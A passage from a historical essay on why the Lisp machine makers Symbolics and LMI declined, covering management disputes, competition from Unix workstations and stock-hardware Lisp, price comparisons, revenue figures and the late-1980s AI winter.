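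Guy Montpetit, a Canadian entrepreneur, was behind Gigamos. Greenblatt became president of its American subsidiary, and in a draft letter to customers GigaMOS Systems promised to keep supplying and servicing the Lambda. Newquist, as Phillips cites him, blames the company's collapse on a lawsuit by a Japanese firm over an unrelated matter. In *LMI Lambda?*, a mailing-list discussion, Hanson (2017) says instead that authorities seized LMI's former assets in the affair surrounding GigaText, another company connected with Montpetit. Hanson had not had lawyers check this, and the two accounts may describe different parts of the same collapse.

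### Academics and experienced managers

Phillips blames management inexperience and "academic bias" for much of what went wrong in the AI industry. She argues that a research group can satisfy its sponsor with a working demonstration, but a company needs a product that a factory can build repeatedly and that solves a customer's problem. The 3600 fits this description, at least in its manufacturing.

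People inside Symbolics also gave evidence for her view. Moon told Graylin and colleagues that a lot of software "got written for its own sake". The company designed its own high-resolution monitors because no supplier sold the kind its engineers wanted, and Moon thought the work on displays, printers and networks had wasted a lot of time. Howard Shrobe, another engineer, said he had always felt that research and development had a hard time controlling the general management, not the other way round. The company consulted its sales and marketing staff only once a product was being manufactured.

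The management episodes of 1984 fit less well. Kulp had come from an MIT laboratory, and selling the 3670 too early was a beginner's mistake. But academic inexperience doesn't explain why the company shipped unfinished machines to record the revenue. Noftsker had been an administrator and a manufacturer, and he was responding to a board that wanted sales. The investors' judgement wasn't always better than the engineers' either. Graylin and colleagues say the investors made Symbolics delay a chip that would have let it sell cheaper machines. Newquist doesn't seem to have blamed only the researchers, since in Barger's timeline AI firms discover in 1984 that their sales and marketing people were "seriously clueless".

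LMI's history makes it harder to argue that professional managers would have saved these companies. Spitnogle, who had spent his career at TI, had been at LMI for more than a year when TI lost patience with LMI's manufacturing. MacKenzie came from one of the most successful computer makers in the country and raised a great deal of money, but LMI was bankrupt less than two years later. He may have come too late, since TI was already selling the Explorer, so his failure doesn't prove that good management was useless. TI had many experienced managers, and its industrial automation and AI business also lost money in 1987. Symbolics, where the researchers had the most influence, sold far more Lisp machines than LMI and outlived it by almost six years.

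## Why general-purpose computers displaced Lisp machines

Symbolics' sales had begun to fall even before LMI went bankrupt. Newquist explained the decline in *AI Trends '88*, his newsletter's report for 1988. He wrote that, given the cost of Lisp workstations, it was "inevitable that users would look for alternate sources", and that Sun Microsystems and Apollo had been quick to supply alternatives. Both companies made general-purpose workstations, which were single-user computers with mass-produced processors that usually ran the Unix operating system. Graylin and colleagues, who quote the report, also give his estimate that customers worldwide had about 7,000 Lisp machines, possibly more than the number of experienced Lisp programmers.

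Weinreb calls that last idea hyperbole. Newquist raised it only as a possibility, and nobody seems to have counted the programmers. But Phillips reports that, because of the excitement about AI, Symbolics sold a lot of machines to people who did not know what to do with them, so Newquist was probably right that skilled users were scarce.

*The Brain Makers* seems to make a similar case, judging by Barger's entries on the saturated market and on personal-computer chips. In his review, Moravec writes that the bubble began to deflate when cheap Unix workstations could run Lisp as well as Lisp machines did. He adds that personal computers followed a few years later, and that client companies found they could build expert systems themselves for less, in C and other languages. Moravec, who knew the field himself, doesn't say how much of this he took from Newquist. Still, Newquist evidently emphasized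 price in 1988, even though the quarrels at Symbolics would have given him plenty of other material.

### How ordinary processors caught up

Lisp machines ran Lisp quickly because their hardware did work, such as checking types, that took an ordinary processor extra instructions. Phillips uses Moore's law to explain why such an advantage tends not to last. In her version, the number of transistors in a given area of a general-purpose chip doubles every 18 months. Graylin and colleagues say that the machines built around Symbolics' own single-chip processor, the Ivory, were about two years late. In 24 months, the number of transistors would grow by a factor of 2^(24/18), or about 2.5. Speed doesn't rise exactly in step with the number of transistors, but a delay of that length was very damaging.

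Symbolics also had to spread the cost of a new design over far fewer sales. Moon recalled a time when selling 3,000 machines a year was a big success. If a new processor cost $15 million to design, that would be $5,000 per machine over 3,000 machines, but only $15 per processor for a chip maker selling a million. P. T. Withington (1991), a Symbolics employee, wrote in *The Lisp Machine: Noble Experiment Or Fabulous Failure?* that Lisp machines always lagged a few generations behind the best mass-produced hardware, because the market was so small that the company had to wait until a technology became affordable. Noftsker writes on his Wikipedia user page that "Moore's Law passed us by" before Symbolics could switch to ordinary processors.

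Faster chips mattered more because Lisp no longer ran badly on them. Richard Gabriel founded Lucid in 1984 to write Lisp systems for general-purpose computers, which programmers called stock hardware. In a talk, *AI: Winter of Our Discontent*, Gabriel (2024) says Lucid supplied every workstation and mainframe maker except Tektronix, and by 1987 several companies had competent versions of Lisp. Compilers had improved too. Withington explains that the new RISC processors, which execute very simple instructions very fast, left more work to the compiler. Compiler writers therefore had to solve many of the problems that microcode had handled on a Lisp machine.

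Withington maintained in 1991 that Lisp machines still matched or beat the latest RISC computers on Lisp benchmarks and large applications. He was defending his employer's product, and Gabriel had been selling the alternative. Weinreb's judgement is probably the fairest, since he conceded, against his own company's interest, that Lisp on ordinary hardware was "not quite as good as ours, but good enough for most purposes".

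Common Lisp, a standard version of the language, made it easier for users to leave Lisp machines. DARPA wanted to pay for only one Lisp, so Gabriel brought the rival groups together and pressed them into compromises that became the standard. A program written in Common Lisp needed fewer changes to move from a Symbolics machine to a Sun. DARPA had paid for many of the Lisp machines, but the standard it encouraged helped their competitors. Two of Common Lisp's five main designers, Moon and Weinreb, were from Symbolics.

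Unix gave customers another reason to switch. When Symbolics started, every computer manufacturer wrote its own software, so a new company was at no special disadvantage in doing so. But programmers could move Unix software between different makers' workstations, and a large stock of it built up. Weinreb says many customers needed to work with programs that did not run on a Symbolics machine, or wanted to spread the cost of a computer over other jobs as well. They came to see the Lisp machine as special-purpose hardware. He adds that Symbolics had excellent tools for writing Fortran, C and Ada but never advertised them. Even so, Noftsker admitted to Graylin and colleagues that a well-written database would run faster on a VAX, Digital Equipment Corporation's general-purpose computer. This was a serious weakness in selling to companies that kept their records in databases.

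Those companies also had few Lisp programmers. Their computing departments had to connect each expert system to existing databases and programs, and Phillips thinks having to do this in Lisp is one reason customers put so few of the systems into use. Early in 1987 Tech Monitor reported a "sudden rush" by AI software companies, such as Carnegie Group, to rewrite their tools in C. Customers could already run expert systems without a Lisp machine because of Common Lisp, and the new tools removed the need for Lisp as well.

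### The price comparison

*AI Trends '88* listed Symbolics 3600-series machines at $36,000 to $125,000. Graylin and colleagues compare this with a Sun that started at $14,000 and could run Lisp well enough for development, but they give no source for the Sun price. Later in 1988, Tech Monitor reported the prices of two new Symbolics products, the XL400 workstation and the MacIvory (an Apple Macintosh with an Ivory board).

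| Machine | Price | Multiple of a $14,000 Sun |
|---|---|---|
| MacIvory, complete system | $21,900 | 1.6 |
| Cheapest 3600-series machine | $36,000 | 2.6 |
| XL400 | $64,900 | 4.6 |
| Most expensive 3600-series machine | $125,000 | 8.9 |

The highest multiple is a little unfair to Symbolics, because it compares the company's best-equipped machine with Sun's cheapest. A Sun at the starting price may also have needed more memory and a separate Lisp system.

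Knight told Phillips that a Symbolics machine cost $25,000 to $30,000, about twice as much as a Sun, but was much better and hugely more productive. His figures imply that a Sun cost $12,500 to $15,000, which is close to the $14,000 in the student paper. So he and Newquist differ mainly in which Symbolics machine they compare with a Sun. Knight's range falls between the prices of the MacIvory and the cheapest 3600, though he was recalling prices more than ten years later.

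For a programmer, Knight's argument is good. Suppose a programmer cost an employer $60,000 a year in pay and overheads. The cheapest 3600 cost $22,000 more than the Sun. If its better tools raised the programmer's output by only 20%, they would be worth $12,000 a year and would repay the difference in under two years. The purchase could therefore be justified without the tenfold gain that Noftsker claimed.

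The calculation is different for people who only run the finished program, because they don't benefit from better programming tools. A company that gave its program to 50 employees would pay 50 × $22,000 = $1.1 million more for Symbolics machines than for Suns. Customers who admired the Lisp machine could therefore buy a few for development and choose other computers for delivering the program to users. Patrick Winston told Graylin and colleagues that Symbolics was "doomed" from the start because it ignored delivery, and that it would probably have stalled even without a crash in AI.

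Weinreb disagrees that the company ignored these users. It planned to sell through firms that would combine their own programs with Symbolics hardware, but just one, the computer-aided design company ICAD, ever built a product that ran only on Symbolics machines. So Symbolics understood the need but failed to meet it, and by 1988 it was helping customers deliver programs on other companies' computers. It offered Cloe, which ran Lisp programs on personal computers with Intel's 80386 processor. Each delivered copy cost between $60 and $625, depending on volume. To match the revenue from one of its cheapest 3600s, Symbolics would have had to sell 58 copies at the highest price or 600 at the lowest. According to Graylin and colleagues, the board had cancelled an earlier project with Intel for the same kind of processor in the mid-1980s to save money.

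### Symbolics after 1986

The company's accounts, as Graylin and colleagues report them, show how quickly hardware sales fell:

| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |

The company's product revenue fell by $46 million, or 45%, in two years. Service revenue, which included training and consulting, doubled over the same period, but the extra $12.9 million replaced only 28% of that loss. Existing customers apparently kept using their machines and paying for help with them, while fewer people bought new ones or buyers paid less.

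Phillips, probably following Newquist, writes that the price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, an average of about 19% a year. An analyst quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *More Layoffs at High-Tech Firms* (1989) estimated that computer prices in general were falling 25% a year, which would have brought $140,000 down to about $25,000 in the same time. By that estimate, Symbolics's prices fell quickly, but more slowly than those of computers in general.

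The same figures give a rough idea of how many customers it lost. If prices kept falling by 19% a year, the average machine in 1988 sold for about two thirds of the 1986 price. Product revenue fell to 55% of its earlier level, so unit sales would have fallen by only about 17%. The true drop may have been larger, since the starting price probably fell faster than the average price. But lower prices could account for much of the lost revenue.

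Symbolics lost $18.1 million, after charges, in the first quarter of fiscal 1987, which ended in the autumn of 1986. In early 1987 it laid off 160 people, 17% of its staff, including the vice-presidents for engineering and for sales and marketing. Brian Sear, a former executive at the electronics company GenRad, had become chief operating officer in December 1986. He cut costs and restrained research spending, which made him unpopular. He also wanted to sell software separately from hardware and to market as broadly as Sun did. Noftsker wanted to concentrate on expensive machines for symbolic processing, and the research staff took his side.

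The cuts reduced operating expenses by about 16% in a year but did not bring back profits. Tech Monitor reported a loss of $4.5 million on sales of $24 million for the quarter to 4 October 1987. Sales for the whole fiscal year were $81.1 million, so the other three quarters must have averaged only $19 million.

The board lost patience with Noftsker and Sear early in 1988. Graylin and colleagues say it forced both men out, while Phillips says they took their dispute to the board and decided to resign. Tech Monitor reported that Sear gave up all his posts but Noftsker stayed for a time as non-executive chairman. A committee of executives ran the company until the board found a new chief. The committee included John Kulp, who had hurt orders in 1984 by selling the 3670 early.

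Jay Wurts took over as chief executive later that year and cut the workforce to 450. He also inherited ten-year leases in Burlington, Massachusetts, and Los Angeles, which Symbolics had signed in 1986 because it expected to keep growing. The company struggled to sublet the space during an office glut, and Weinreb says this cost it a great deal of money.

With its add-in boards, Symbolics tried to sell to the owners of ordinary computers instead of competing with those computers. The MacIvory appeared in 1988, after a similar product from Texas Instruments, and the board alone was to cost $10,900. In 1989 Symbolics announced an Ivory board for Sun workstations. Customers could now run Symbolics software alongside the usual Macintosh or Unix programs, which answered one of their main objections. Weinreb thinks the company kept choosing the wrong hardware, first the Macintosh and later Digital's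 Alpha processor, and that it was all "too little, too late". The boards still needed a processor that only Symbolics made, so they did little to reduce the cost of keeping up with larger chip makers.

Phillips writes that Symbolics nevertheless began to show profits again. By 1991 it was about a sixth of its former size, according to Withington. A new chief executive, Kenneth Tarpey, sold parts of the business and concentrated on software tools, and the company began rewriting its Lisp products in C++. It filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 1993. Symbolics was still filing reports with the US securities regulator in June 1996, when it gave notice of a transaction in its assets (Symbolics 1996). Newquist's 1994 edition appeared too early to cover that filing.

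### The AI winter and defence money

Many accounts attribute the failure of the Lisp machine companies to the AI winter, the decline in AI funding and interest that began in the late 1980s. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), a column in *Communications of the ACM*, the historian Thomas Haigh argues that government money and exaggerated hopes for expert systems had inflated the boom. Companies then found that programs meant to replace experts required them to hire new experts to maintain the rules. Digital had the most famous expert systems, which it said saved more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it needed 59 technical staff to maintain them. Few other companies could afford that. Customers who gave up on expert systems had no reason to buy more machines to run them.

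DARPA started its large Strategic Computing programme in 1983, partly to put AI into military vehicles. Haigh writes that DARPA abandoned the main vehicle project at the end of 1987 and later moved its computing money towards numerical work on very fast computers. Phillips thinks such cuts hurt AI companies badly because their academic origins had made them dependent on government customers.

Graylin and colleagues blame part of the fall in Symbolics' sales on the end of Star Wars, the missile-defence programme. Weinreb replies that their argument becomes correct if "DARPA" replaces "Star Wars" throughout. The dates support him, because President Reagan announced Star Wars only in March 1983, too late to explain the first years of demand for Lisp machines, and the programme continued until 1993, long after Symbolics' sales had started to fall.

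DARPA's cuts and the backlash against expert systems also probably came too late to have started Symbolics's decline. Weinreb and Gabriel both date the AI winter to about 1988, and DARPA gave up its vehicle at the end of 1987, but Symbolics was already losing money in the autumn of 1986. Phillips describes 1986 as a year when AI was "definitely hot" and the press was giving expert-system companies heavy publicity. Some customers may have lost faith before the press did. The AI winter better explains why Symbolics could not recover, because when the company finally had cheaper products to sell, in late 1988, fewer people wanted Lisp on any computer.

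### Saturation and management

Francis Feeney, a lawyer at Symbolics, said in 1988 that nobody had asked whether a broader market would exist once the company had saturated its first one. Phillips similarly writes that by 1987 everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one. This is plausible, but it depends on the price. A market saturated at $100,000 can still have many buyers at $14,000, and many people who might have bought a second or cheaper Lisp machine could buy a Sun instead. Saturation and competition from workstations are therefore hard to separate.

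Bad management can't be the whole explanation, because companies with very different managers also left the business. Xerox moved its Lisp machines into a separate company in 1988 and closed it the next year. Texas Instruments dropped the Explorer in early 1991. Computer makers near Boston that had little to do with AI were also in trouble. In 1989 Data General announced 2,200 job cuts, 16% of its workforce, and Wang reported a quarterly loss of $375 million. The Christian Science Monitor reported that experts blamed heavy bureaucracy as well as a changing market, so academics were not the only poor managers. Weinreb names Data General among the companies that, like Symbolics, built both their own hardware and software.

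Managers did affect how long Symbolics lasted and how much it had left to sell. Without the leases, it might have survived longer as a small, profitable company. It might also have done better by selling its software sooner. Graylin and colleagues say that many potential customers between 1986 and 1988 wanted only the software but had to buy a machine to get it, and that Symbolics did not switch entirely to software until 1993. Sear's plan to separate the software from the hardware therefore looks sensible, though it would have made it easier for customers to stop buying the hardware, which still brought in most of the revenue.

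Lucid had sold Lisp for ordinary computers since 1984, without the expense of making processors, but it did not survive as an independent company either. By 1999 its Lisp belonged to another software firm, Harlequin. Knight thought Symbolics's management was never better than mediocre, but he told Phillips that the company would probably have struggled even with good managers.
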